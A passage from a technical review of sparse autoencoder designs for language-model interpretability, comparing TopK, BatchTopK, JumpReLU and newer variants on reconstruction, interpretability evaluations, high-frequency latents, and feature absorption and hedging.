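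TopK's advantage over ReLU grew with the size of the SAE. The other SAEs had about as few dead latents as the TopK ones, or fewer, so dead latents don't explain the advantage. Results on GPT-4 were similar, though Gao and colleagues are less confident in those runs. The comparison did not include JumpReLU with an L0 penalty, which later matched or slightly beat TopK on Gemma 2 9B.

Fixing $k$ also makes it easier to study how the error depends on the size of the SAE, since L0 stays the same. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted the normalised squared error of SAEs with $M$ latents, trained to convergence, with

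$$\exp(-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln M - 0.042\,\ln k\,\ln M) + \exp(-1.32 - 0.085\ln k).$$

For 16,384 latents and $k = 32$, the fitted error is 0.51. Making the dictionary eight times larger lowers it to 0.42, and quadrupling $k$ instead lowers it to 0.43. The second term doesn't depend on $M$, so with $k = 32$ the fitted error never falls below 0.20, however large the dictionary. Gao and colleagues suggest that some of this remaining error may be unstructured noise in the activations, which no dictionary of reasonable size could capture. The fit holds only when $k$ is small compared with the number of dimensions.

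### Changing the number after training

The weights of a TopK SAE don't fix $k$, so a researcher can train the SAE with one value and run it with another. Ideally, the few strongest latents would give a rough reconstruction and each further latent would improve it.

Gao and colleagues found that this works only up to about the training value. When they raised $k$ a little after training, the squared error kept falling, but raising it further made the error much worse, though the effect on the model's predictions was milder. They describe this as a kind of overfitting to $k$. A likely reason is that latents far down the ranking don't contribute to the output during training, so the squared error doesn't correct their pre-activations.

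Their remedy, Multi-TopK, adds a second reconstruction to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_k + \tfrac{1}{8}\,\mathcal{L}_{4k}.$$

With $k = 32$, the SAE reconstructs each token once from its top 32 latents and once from its top 128. These two reconstructions were enough to make the error fall steadily as the number of allowed latents increased, but they slightly raised the error at 32 latents.

*Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026), which trains SAEs on image models, also acts on latents that TopK would discard, by adding two sparsity penalties on the activations before the TopK step. Such penalties can reduce the activations of latents that just miss selection, but if they also reduce those of the selected latents, they may reintroduce some shrinkage.

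A fixed threshold can replace TopK after training, which lets the number of active latents vary between tokens. For ordinary TopK SAEs, Gao and colleagues found that a threshold worked as well as TopK when the average L0 was below the training $k$, but worse when it was above. With Multi-TopK, the two methods performed nearly equally in both ranges.

Training a ReLU SAE with a low L1 penalty and then applying TopK or a threshold sometimes worked better than training with a higher penalty that gave the same L0. The three isolated features show how this can happen. With $\lambda = 1$, the activations are 0, 0.1 and 1.5, and the squared error is 0.59. With $\lambda = 0.2$, they are 0.2, 0.5 and 1.9. Setting activations below 0.3 to zero then leaves the same two latents active, with a squared error of only 0.11.

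Riggs and Brinkmann found that such a cut raised the prediction loss, but they compared an SAE with itself before the cut, when it had twice as many active latents. Their finding therefore doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues' result, which suggests that comparisons with uncut ReLU SAEs can overstate the advantage of newer activation functions.

### Sharing the budget across a batch

The main objection to TopK is that it gives every token the same number of active latents, however much or little information the token contains. Gao and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method and say it would be better to fix only the average number per token.

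Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, do this by ranking the activations of a whole batch together. For a batch of $N$ tokens, BatchTopK keeps the $Nk$ largest activations, whichever tokens they come from. Suppose $N = 2$ and $k = 2$, and the features don't overlap:

| Token | Feature strengths | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0, 0.3, 0.1 | 2.0, 0.3 | 2.0 |
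| Second | 1.5, 1.2, 0.9, 0.2 | 1.5, 1.2 | 1.5, 1.2, 0.9 |

Both methods use four active latents. TopK keeps the 0.3 activation and drops the 0.9, for a total squared error of 0.86. BatchTopK keeps the 0.9 activation instead, which lowers the error to 0.14.

Keeping the largest activations is the best choice when features don't overlap, because leaving one out adds the square of its strength to the error. It may not be the best choice when features overlap. Suppose the dictionary contains $(1, 0)$, $(0.96, 0.28)$ and $(0, 1)$, and the encoder uses the same directions. For $x = (1, 0.5)$ the pre-activations are 1.0, 1.1 and 0.5. With two latents allowed, both TopK and BatchTopK (on a batch of one) keep the first two, which point almost the same way, even though the first and third would reconstruct $x$ exactly. Ranking by size can't detect such mistakes, but training can adjust the encoder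 to avoid some of them.

Ranking a whole batch also makes a token's active latents depend on the other tokens in the batch. To avoid this when the SAE is in use, Bussmann and colleagues replace the ranking with a single threshold, which is the average, over many batches, of the smallest activation kept in each. In the example, the smallest activation kept is 0.9. If it were 0.7 in the next batch, the threshold over those two batches would be 0.8. With this threshold, the trained SAE is a JumpReLU SAE in which all latents share one threshold.

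As a result, the L0 of a BatchTopK SAE can differ from its target. In *SoftSAE*, Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) trained BatchTopK SAEs on CLIP, a model that links images with text, and tested them on a different image dataset. With a target of 140 active latents, the average was 153.

### BatchTopK against TopK and JumpReLU

Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, using a billion tokens and setting $k$ to 16, 32 and 64. BatchTopK had lower squared error and added loss than TopK on both models, with a few exceptions across dictionary sizes. One BatchTopK SAE used a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. Many of the tokens with very few active latents were the start-of-text marker, which carries little information.

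BatchTopK had mixed results against JumpReLU. On GPT-2 small, it had lower squared error and lower added loss at every sparsity level. On Gemma 2 2B, its squared error was always lower, but its added loss was lower only at $k = 16$. The JumpReLU baselines may not have been at their best, because Bussmann and colleagues used the original bandwidth of 0.001 on both models. That setting assumes rescaled activations, and they don't mention rescaling them. BatchTopK's practical advantage is clearer, because researchers can set the target L0 directly. With JumpReLU and a plain L0 penalty, they have to train several SAEs to find the right penalty weight.

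Ayonrinde independently developed nearly the same method, which he calls Mutual Choice. He also proposes Feature Choice, which divides the budget among latents instead of tokens. With three tokens, six latents and a budget of six activations, TopK activates two latents on each token, while the simplest form of Feature Choice activates each latent on one token. In practice, he gives common latents larger quotas than rare ones, following the frequency curve described above.

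Feature Choice prevents dead latents because every latent has to fire in every batch. On GPT-2 small, it recovered more of the loss than TopK at the same sparsity. But this requirement could also force false activations. Each batch had 1,536 tokens, so a feature that occurs on one token in 10,000 would be missing from about 86% of batches, and its latent would have to fire anyway.

### Letting the input set the number

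In BatchTopK, the number of active latents varies from token to token only because some have more activations above the shared threshold than others. Several later designs compute the number or the threshold from each input.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*, a paper from the 2026 computer vision conference CVPR, use attention, the operation by which language models decide how much weight to give each earlier token. Here the input is compared with every entry of the dictionary to produce a score for each one. A function called sparsemax then turns the scores into activations:

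$$f_i = \max(z_i - \tau,\,0), \qquad \text{with } \tau \text{ chosen so that } \sum_i f_i = 1.$$

If the scores are 2.0, 1.8 and 0.5, the threshold $\tau$ is 1.4 and the activations are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. If the scores are 2.0, 0.5 and 0.4, $\tau$ is 1.0 and only the first latent is active. Inputs with several similar scores therefore activate more latents, and the designer doesn't have to choose $k$.

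The formula has two drawbacks for interpretation. The activations always add up to 1, so they show the relative weights of the latents but not how strongly the features are present. The number of active latents also depends on the overall scale of the scores, so the scale that the SAE learns implicitly affects sparsity. Multiplying the first set of scores by ten gives 20, 18 and 5, which leaves only one latent active even though the proportions are the same.

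On GPT-2 small with 12,288 latents, Wang and colleagues report a normalised squared error of 0.004 for sparsemax, compared with 0.010 for TopK and 0.060 for BatchTopK. These figures are hard to interpret because the methods were not compared at equal L0. TopK and BatchTopK used a fixed $k$ of 32, while sparsemax determined the number of active latents itself. The baseline results are also erratic. With each doubling of the dictionary from 3,072 latents to 24,576, the TopK error goes from 0.014 to 0.059, then to 0.010 and 0.055.

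In the experiments on images, most of the gain came from sparsemax, and attention added little. Wang and colleagues had CLIP classify ImageNet pictures from reconstructions that used only the ten most frequent latents for each class. Accuracy was 22% with a standard ReLU SAE, 24% with attention and ReLU, 40% with a standard encoder and sparsemax, and 42% with attention and sparsemax.

They also suggest using the average number of latents that sparsemax activates, 24 on ImageNet, as the $k$ for other SAEs. On a set of food pictures, reducing $k$ from 32 to 24 raised TopK's accuracy from 30% to 43% with ten latents per class, but lowered it from 55% to 48% with all latents available. BatchTopK improved by about half a percentage point or less in both cases.

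Yao, Zhang and Du (2025), in *AdaptiveK*, choose $k$ according to how complex the text is. They asked GPT-4.1-mini to rate the complexity of passages from 0 to 10 and trained a linear probe to predict the rating from the language model's activations on the last token. A formula converts the prediction into a $k$ between 20 and 320. A passage rated 9.6 got 294 latents, and one rated 1.2 got 95, partly because the probe had predicted 3.2 for it. On Pythia-70M, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.72 with the ratings.

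Yao and colleagues report that AdaptiveK has lower reconstruction error than seven other designs at the same sparsity, including TopK, BatchTopK and Gated SAEs. However, they trained every SAE on only 250,000 activations in batches of 2,048, or about 122 training steps. Bussmann and colleagues trained theirs for about 244,000 steps. The comparison may therefore show which method learns fastest at the start, not which is best after full training. AdaptiveK also keeps a small L1 penalty, so it doesn't entirely remove the cause of shrinkage. A difficult passage also doesn't necessarily need many latents on every token, since even a physics paper contains many simple tokens, such as commas.

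SoftSAE learns the number of active latents from the reconstruction task. A small network reads the activation vector and predicts $\hat{k}$, which need not be a whole number. A smooth version of TopK then gives each latent a weight between 0 and 1 so that the weights add up to $\hat{k}$. Because the weights change gradually with $\hat{k}$, gradient descent can adjust the prediction. The loss adds a penalty when the average $\hat{k}$ approaches or exceeds a chosen budget. Near the end of training, Stępień and colleagues freeze the small network and switch to ordinary TopK, because otherwise the SAE can pass information through many latents with tiny weights.

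The predictions look sensible on images. Pictures of single birds against plain backgrounds got a low $\hat{k}$, while pictures with several objects or written text got a high one. Blurring or painting over parts of a complex picture lowered the prediction. Covering those parts with black rectangles lowered it less, apparently because the rectangles' sharp edges count as content.

Stępień and colleagues argue that BatchTopK's variation is largely incidental, since several high activations may reflect redundancy, as in the example with two nearly parallel directions. But their own results on Gemma 2 2B show no gain in reconstruction from predicting the number separately. The table gives the share of variance explained, with the measured L0 in brackets:

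| Target $k$ | TopK | BatchTopK | SoftSAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82.8% (20.0) | 83.1% (19.5) | 82.1% (18.0) |
| 80 | 88.2% (80.0) | 88.2% (75.6) | 87.4% (74.4) |
| 320 | 92.7% (320.0) | 92.8% (302.3) | 92.0% (302.4) |

BatchTopK explains as much variance as TopK with slightly fewer active latents, so letting the number of active latents vary between inputs helps only a little here. SoftSAE explains slightly less variance than BatchTopK at nearly the same L0, and it took about six hours to train, compared with two and a half for BatchTopK. Stępień and colleagues argue for SoftSAE mainly on the quality of its latents.

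## Are the resulting features easier to interpret?

Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee latents that people can understand. Anthropic's tanh SAEs of early 2024 recovered more of the loss than L1 SAEs, but their latents were much harder to interpret. Several groups therefore checked whether Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs had the same problem.

### Human ratings

For the Gated SAE paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had people rate 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B and 192 from Gemma-7B. Half came from Gated SAEs and half from ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, and the raters did not know which were which. They judged whether some explanation fitted each latent's behaviour, especially on its strongest examples, and answered No, Maybe or Yes, scored as 0, 1 or 2.

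The researchers paired latents that had the same rater, model, layer and site. The Gated latents scored 0.13 points higher on average, which is equivalent to scoring one step higher in 22 of the 171 pairs and the same in the rest. The confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.26, but it is labeled 90% in the text and 95% in a figure caption. A one-sided test of whether Gated latents are more interpretable gave p = 0.06, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

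Rajamanoharan and colleagues conclude that the two kinds are similarly interpretable. The data are also consistent with Gated SAEs being modestly more interpretable, and make it unlikely that they are much less so. All the raters were authors or their colleagues, so people with less practice might judge the latents differently.

In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues repeated the exercise with Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 9B. They picked 81 SAEs, 27 of each type, covering three layers, three sites and three sparsity levels (an L0 near 20, 75 or 150). Five raters each judged one latent from every SAE, which gave 405 ratings. This time the raters saw examples from the whole range of activation strengths and decided whether the latent was mostly monosemantic, meaning it responded to one thing. The ratings were similar for all three types.

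With 135 ratings per type, the study could still have missed a moderate difference. If about half the latents of each type were rated Yes, sampling error alone could shift the measured difference between two types by about 12 percentage points either way.

Anthropic's June 2024 comparison included standard L1, Gated and TopK SAEs. Its researchers rated 100 latents without knowing which SAE each came from. They scored each latent from 1 to 5 on how consistently it followed a pattern, and again from 1 to 5 on how complex the pattern was, from a single token such as an opening bracket to an idea such as "feelings of togetherness". They found no discernible difference between the SAEs, but warned that their error bars are probably too narrow because a couple of unintelligible latents can shift an average a lot.

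### Automated scores

Automated scoring makes much larger samples possible. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used Google's Gemini Flash model to explain 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs and predict their activations from the explanations. The average correlation between predicted and real activations was slightly higher for JumpReLU than for Gated SAEs, but correlations varied far more among latents within each type than the averages differed between types.

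With so many latents, chance is unlikely to explain even a small difference in the averages. But the averages combine SAEs with different levels of sparsity, so two types can have different averages just because one has more sparse SAEs. Suppose sparse SAEs score 0.6 and dense ones 0.4, whatever their type. A type with three sparse SAEs and two dense ones would average 0.52, and a type with two sparse and three dense would average 0.48.

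Gemini Flash also predicted activations on the same passages it had used to write the explanations, with the true activations hidden. This makes it hard to detect explanations that are too narrow. If a latent fires on every day of the week but the passages happen to mention only Monday, the explanation "mentions of Monday" will score well.

As a control, the researchers scored a JumpReLU SAE with random weights on the residual stream at layer 20. It did much worse than the trained SAEs, but its average correlation was still clearly above zero. A positive score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has learned anything, and differences between SAEs are more informative.

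Anthropic used automated scoring to assess the interpretability of 200 to 250 latents from each of four SAEs. A Gated SAE and a TopK SAE with 20 active latents scored as well as a standard SAE that had a far higher squared error. This suggests that the better reconstruction did not make the latents less interpretable. However, Anthropic notes that the newer SAEs have many fewer weak activations, which may simply make their activations easier to predict.

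### What about weak activations?

Activation functions differ most in how they treat weak activations, but some of these tests left those out or gave them less attention. Anthropic's raters did not see the weakest activations, because these look so different in Gated and TopK SAEs that they would have revealed the SAE type. The raters in the Gated study concentrated on the strongest examples. This matters because a latent can have a clear meaning when it is strongly active and little meaning when it is weakly active, as with the Arabic latent described earlier.

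Gao and colleagues compared TopK with ReLU on a random sample of all nonzero activations. They used Neuron to Graph, a method that explains a latent with short token patterns instead of English sentences. The method takes a passage that activates the latent and removes tokens from the beginning as long as the latent keeps at least half its original activation. It then replaces each remaining token with a blank to see whether that token matters. If a latent fires on "don't stop" but not on "stop" alone, blanking "don't" turns the latent off, so "don't" stays in the pattern.

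The researchers built each explanation from up to 16 of a latent's activations and tested it on others. Recall is the share of the latent's activations that the explanation predicts, and precision is the share of predicted activations that occur. With the same number of latents and a similar L0, explanations for TopK latents had more than 1.5 times the recall of those for ReLU latents and more than 90% of their precision.

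Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that TopK latents have fewer spurious activations. That would explain the higher recall, since no short pattern can predict activations that are mostly noise. The lower precision may come from the competition between TopK latents described earlier. Deleting the weak activations of a trained ReLU SAE might give some of the same benefit.

The method can only express simple token patterns, so we can't use it to determine whether TopK also helps with abstract latents. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that many of the random activations they examined, especially for GPT-4, were still not monosemantic enough.

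The human study in *Jumping Ahead* did show raters the weak activations, and it found no difference between Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs. But all three use some kind of threshold to remove weak activations, so the two results are compatible. Latents with a threshold may be cleaner than ReLU latents, while how the SAE sets the threshold may matter much less.

### Separating the meanings of a word

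One later study favours ReLU. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SAEs distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words. GPT-2 small receives the same token for "space" in "the astronauts walked in outer space" and "the space between his teeth", but a good SAE should represent the two meanings with different latents.

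Their dataset has 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, and the word has the same meaning in half of them. For each pair, they checked whether the same latent was the most active one on the word in both sentences. Ideally, this happens only when the meaning is the same. They scored the results with F1, which combines precision and recall for recognising pairs with the same meaning. ReLU scored highest, followed by JumpReLU and TopK.

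This is a reason to doubt that better reconstruction brings better latents, but it is weak evidence about the activation functions as researchers normally use them. The TopK SAEs had 96, 192 or 384 active latents, although GPT-2 small's activations have only 768 dimensions. Gao and colleagues found that many of the usual trends break down when the number of active latents approaches the number of dimensions. In the word test, recall improved as $k$ fell, so TopK might do better at a more typical value such as 32. Minegishi and colleagues also varied $k$ and the JumpReLU threshold instead of comparing SAEs at equal L0. By default, they trained the SAEs on the same kind of sentences they used in the test.

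The F1 score is also hard to interpret on its own. An SAE in which one latent was always the strongest would treat every pair as having the same meaning. It would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 score of 0.67 without distinguishing any meanings. Minegishi and colleagues point out that the strongest latent doesn't have to represent the word's meaning. An SAE could distinguish the two senses of "space" perfectly with its second-strongest latent, and the F1 score wouldn't reflect it.

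### Random models and random SAEs

A more basic problem, raised by work from 2025 and 2026, is that SAEs can get good interpretability scores without revealing anything the language model has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson et al., 2025) examined this problem in Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

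They trained TopK SAEs on the ordinary models and on several random versions. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers with the same mean and variance. In another, they kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that first represent each token) and randomised everything else. They also used the models before any training. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared, so its input contained no information about the text.

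A language model wrote explanations for 100 latents from each SAE. It then used each explanation to judge whether the marked tokens in a passage were those where the latent was active. In the larger models, the scores for the random versions were often close to those for the trained model, while the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random was wider in small models such as Pythia-70M. Standard measures of reconstruction were also often similar for the trained and random versions.

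The latents were different, however. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained models, the entropy rose from layer to layer, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random versions it stayed low, so their latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens. Such latents are easy to explain and therefore score well.

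These SAEs may still describe the random models correctly. Text already has a sparse structure, since any particular word is rare. A random network can preserve much of that structure, so a high score is not evidence of learned computation. Heap and colleagues also point out that Karvonen and colleagues, using SAEs on chess models, found considerably more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. Tests based on known properties may therefore avoid the problem, at least in board games.

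*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) keeps the language model intact but freezes part of the SAE, such as the encoder or the decoder, at random values and trains the rest. These SAEs performed about as well as fully trained ones on four kinds of evaluation, including reconstruction and automated interpretability, and some of their latents seemed to represent abstract concepts. The random SAE in *Jumping Ahead*, which had no trained parts, did much worse. Training only part of an SAE therefore seems to be enough for a good score.

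The result for frozen decoders points to a gap in most of these tests, which don't check whether the model being studied uses a latent's decoder direction. People and language models judge the latent by the text that activates it, which depends on the encoder. If a Gated SAE learns better decoder directions than a ReLU SAE, interpretability ratings may not show it.

None of these random baselines compares ReLU with Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, so they don't overturn the 2024 finding that latents from all four are about equally interpretable. They do make that finding less informative, because an activation function that led an SAE to learn more single-token latents could get a higher automated score while revealing less about the model. Anthropic's complexity scale could detect this, but its raters looked at only 100 latents.

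### High-frequency latents

All the human studies could also have missed a small group of latents that are active much of the time. In Rajamanoharan and colleagues' SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, at most 0.06% of latents fired on more than 10% of tokens. Even at 0.06%, a random sample of 135 latents has about an 8% chance of including one of them.

Anyone who looks up the active latents on a token will constantly see high-frequency latents. Eighty latents that each fire on at least 10% of tokens add at least 8 to L0, the average number of latents active per token. Scores that count every latent equally therefore provide little information about these high-frequency latents.

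JumpReLU and TopK SAEs have more latents that fire on a large share of tokens than Gated SAEs do, and JumpReLU SAEs have no more of them than TopK SAEs. This order depends on the cutoff, however. At a cutoff of 1% of tokens, Gated SAEs have about as many as JumpReLU SAEs, and considerably more when L0 is higher. At an L0 of about 70, Gated SAEs have many latents that fire on between 1% and 10% of tokens, more than the other two types have.

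High-frequency latents can be considered a defect because people usually can't explain them. In some TopK SAEs with a high $k$, Anthropic found several latents that fired on 20% to 50% of tokens and had no clear explanation. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also found high-frequency JumpReLU latents less interpretable than others, though they became rarer and more interpretable in sparser SAEs. The poor interpretability of these latents motivated the frequency penalty described earlier.

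Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, argue that high-frequency latents represent real signals in the language model. They took an SAE trained on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and found the subspace spanned by its high-frequency latents. They removed that subspace from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no high-frequency latents. If such latents were only a by-product of training, new ones should have appeared in other directions. Removing the subspace of an equal number of rarer latents had much less effect on how many high-frequency latents appeared. Training for longer did not reduce their number.

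They also confirmed that these latents tend to come in opposite pairs in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs. They compared each latent with every other latent, multiplied the cosine similarity of the two encoder directions by that of the two decoder directions, and took the highest product as the latent's score. Two latents whose encoder and decoder similarities were both −0.95 would score 0.90. Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9.

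Sun and colleagues then looked for what the latents represent, mainly in JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, and described six kinds:

| Kind | What the latents follow |
|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text |
| Context-binding | The current topic, with a different meaning in each text |
| Nullspace | Directions that barely affect which token comes next, some of which control how certain the model is |
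| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token |
| Meaningful-word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb |
| PCA | The direction in which activations vary most |

Several of these latents would be hard to recognise from the text that activates them. One alphabet latent is active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens whose prediction it affects most begin with R. A rater looking for a pattern in the current tokens would probably miss this, because the latent affects the prediction of the next token.

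Some nullspace latents look equally meaningless in text. But when the researchers removed one pair's directions from the activations, the entropy of the model's predictions fell, meaning the predictions became more certain. The effect was much smaller when they prevented the model from rescaling its activations in response, which suggests the model uses these directions to adjust how certain its predictions are.

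The context-binding latents are a problem for any test that requires one explanation per latent. A pair at layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations towards one latent or the other while it continued a text, and a language model then judged which latent's examples the continuation resembled. It rated 4% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text and 71% when they came from other texts. These latents might therefore track whichever topic is current, though Sun and colleagues can't rule out that they represent some general property that is hard to name.

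The 2024 findings that JumpReLU and TopK SAEs have more high-frequency latents, and that people find them hard to explain, still hold. The retraining experiment makes it unlikely that these latents are just artefacts, but it doesn't show that each one matches a single feature. High-frequency latents are often active together, so an SAE can reconstruct the same subspace with many different sets of directions, and the directions it learns may be mixtures of the model's own features. Sun and colleagues accept this, and suspect that some of the latents are noisy combinations of rarer features. They explain less than half of the high-frequency latents they found.

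If the model has signals that are active most of the time, an SAE with few high-frequency latents has to spread them over several rarer latents or leave them out of the reconstruction. Both may happen in Gated SAEs, which have more latents that are active 1% to 10% of the time and reconstruct less accurately than JumpReLU SAEs at the same L0. Sun and colleagues suggest reserving some SAE capacity for these signals instead of penalising the latents that represent them.

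## How does the choice change which features are learned?

JumpReLU and TopK remove the shrinkage that L1 causes, but they can still learn the wrong latents. Every design described so far pushes the SAE to use few latents at a time, and a wrong dictionary can sometimes use fewer than the correct one.

### How absorption saves a latent

Suppose a language model represents "animal" and "dog" as two perpendicular directions of length 1. On a token about a dog, both features are present with strength 1. On tokens about other animals, only "animal" is present.

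The correct dictionary has one latent for each feature, so both latents are active on a dog token. But there is a cheaper dictionary. Point the dog latent's decoder direction halfway between the two features, and make the animal latent switch off on dogs. The dog latent can then reconstruct the whole dog token by itself, with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$:

| On a dog token | Correct dictionary | Cheaper dictionary |
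|---|---|---|
| Active latents | animal, dog | dog |
| Squared error | 0 | 0 |
| L0 | 2 | 1 |
| L1 | 2 | 1.41 |

The encoder can easily implement this. If the animal latent's encoder direction is "animal" minus "dog", its pre-activation is 1 on a cat and 0 on a dog.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) calls this failure absorption, because the specific latent has absorbed the general feature. It is easy to miss because the animal latent still responds to cats, horses and fish. A person who looks at its strongest examples will conclude that it detects animals, and nothing in those examples shows that it fails to respond to dogs.

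They also prove that L1 rewards each small step towards absorption. Let the animal latent's encoder subtract a share $\delta$ of "dog", and let the dog latent's decoder direction include the same share of "animal". The reconstruction stays perfect for every $\delta$ from 0 to 1. If we weight activations by decoder length, the penalty on a dog token is

$$(1-\delta)+\sqrt{1+\delta^2},$$

which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41. (The proof itself leaves out the weighting, so its penalty falls from 2 to 1.) L0 stays at 2 until the animal latent drops below its threshold. This may make absorption harder to reach with an L0 penalty, but the final saving is still there.

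Counting bits instead of latents doesn't solve the problem either. If "animal" is present on 25% of tokens and "dog" on 5%, recording separately whether each latent is on takes 1.10 bits per token with the correct dictionary and 1.01 with the absorbing one.

TopK and BatchTopK have no sparsity penalty to reduce, but absorption frees an active latent that they can use for something else. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in a BatchTopK SAE trained on 12 artificial features with $k = 2$. The frequencies they give imply an average of 2.14 features per input, so the correct dictionary needed slightly more active latents than the SAE could use, while the absorbing dictionary needed only 1.9. With a larger $k$, both dictionaries could have reconstructed every input, and the squared error would not have favoured either. The experiment therefore does not show whether BatchTopK absorbs features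 when $k$ is large enough.

### Partial absorption

In another test, Chanin and colleagues trained an L1 SAE with four latents on four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned all four correctly. When one feature could occur only together with a second, more general feature, the latent for the specific feature absorbed the general one. The latents for the other two features stayed correct.

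Those features always had a strength of exactly 1. When the researchers let the general feature's strength vary, its latent no longer switched off completely:

| Strength of general feature | Strength of specific feature | Activation of general latent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 |

The merged decoder direction contains the two features in a fixed ratio, so the general latent activates weakly to supply the rest when "animal" is stronger than that ratio implies. These small activations look like the noise that newer activation functions remove. A JumpReLU threshold of 0.3 would remove both the 0.22 and 0.12 activations, turning partial absorption into complete absorption.

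Absorption can occur even when the hierarchy is imperfect. When the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent's activation fell from 1.00 to 0.67 on inputs that contained both.

### First letters in Gemma 2 2B

To look for absorption in a real model, Chanin and colleagues used a general feature whose correct answers they knew, the first letter of a word. They showed Gemma 2 2B a few words with their first letters, then asked for the first letter of a new word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the residual stream and looked for the SAE latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe. They used JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

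None of these SAEs recognised first letters as well as the probes did. In one SAE at layer 3, with an L0 of 59, a latent that appeared to represent "starts with S" had an F1 score of 0.81. It was active on most words beginning with S, but not on "short". A different latent, which responds to variants of "short", was active instead.

The "short" latent's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main S latent's. But the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

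The researchers tested whether the language model uses this contribution. They measured the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other letters. Setting the "short" latent to zero changed this difference far more than zeroing any other latent did. After they removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent, zeroing it no longer had a significant effect. This is strong evidence that the "short" latent had taken over representing the letter S.

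The absorption rate estimates how often this happens. It is the fraction of words correctly assigned to the letter by the probe that met two conditions: every main latent for the letter was off, and one other latent was at least slightly aligned with the probe and had a much larger effect on the model's answer than any other latent.

Absorption was more common in wider SAEs and in sparser ones. Chanin and colleagues found it in every SAE they tested, including L1 SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B and TopK SAEs for the Llama model. They tested few SAEs without JumpReLU, so the results don't show which activation function leads to the least absorption.

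The measure probably undercounts absorption, since it ignores partial absorption and cases where several latents absorb a feature together. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because the model has moved the letter information to another token by that point. However, first letters may be unusually prone to absorption. SAEs have many latents for particular words, and a word like "short" always starts with S, so perfect hierarchies are common in this task.

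Several latents can also share a concept through feature splitting rather than absorption. For example, one SAE had separate latents for uppercase and lowercase L. Splitting causes less trouble than absorption because a person can find both latents and combine them.

### What happens when the dictionary is too small?

Absorption gets worse in wider SAEs, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that narrower ones have a different problem, which it calls hedging. If a feature has no latent of its own, latents for correlated features include part of it.

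Take an SAE with a single latent and the same two features. Suppose 30% of inputs contain only "animal" and 10% contain both "animal" and "dog". If the latent represents "animal" exactly, it misses "dog" on 10% of inputs, for an average squared error of 0.1. Now tilt both its encoder and decoder directions by an angle $\varphi$ towards "dog". The average error becomes

$$0.3\sin^2\varphi + 0.1\,(1-\sin 2\varphi).$$

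The first term is the new error on inputs with only "animal", and the second is the remaining error on inputs with both. The total reaches its minimum of 0.07 at about 17 degrees. The best latent for reconstruction is therefore about 0.96 "animal" plus 0.29 "dog", rather than either feature alone.

The causes of hedging and absorption differ:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| What favours it | The reward for using few latents | The squared error |
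| Latents available | One for each feature | Too few for all the features |
| Relation between features | One usually implies the other | Any correlation |
| Effect of a wider SAE | Worse | Better |
| Effect on a latent | Its encoder and decoder directions differ | Both directions change in the same way |

Negative correlations also cause hedging. If "dog" were less likely when "animal" was present, the animal latent would include a negative amount of "dog". In Chanin and colleagues' experiment, when the two features were independent, the latent represented its own feature correctly, and the decoder bias took on the average contribution of the missing feature.

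A strong L1 penalty can prevent some hedging. If "dog" sometimes occurs without "animal", an "animal" latent that also includes "dog" is active more often, so its penalty is larger. But the penalty doesn't help in a strict hierarchy, because including "dog" never activates the latent on additional inputs. It doesn't help with negative correlations either, because subtracting a feature doesn't make the latent more active.

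To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and trained it further. They also trained the original SAE for just as long without the extra latents. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should move away from that feature. They measured how much the old decoder directions changed along the 64 new ones, then subtracted the change along 64 random directions.

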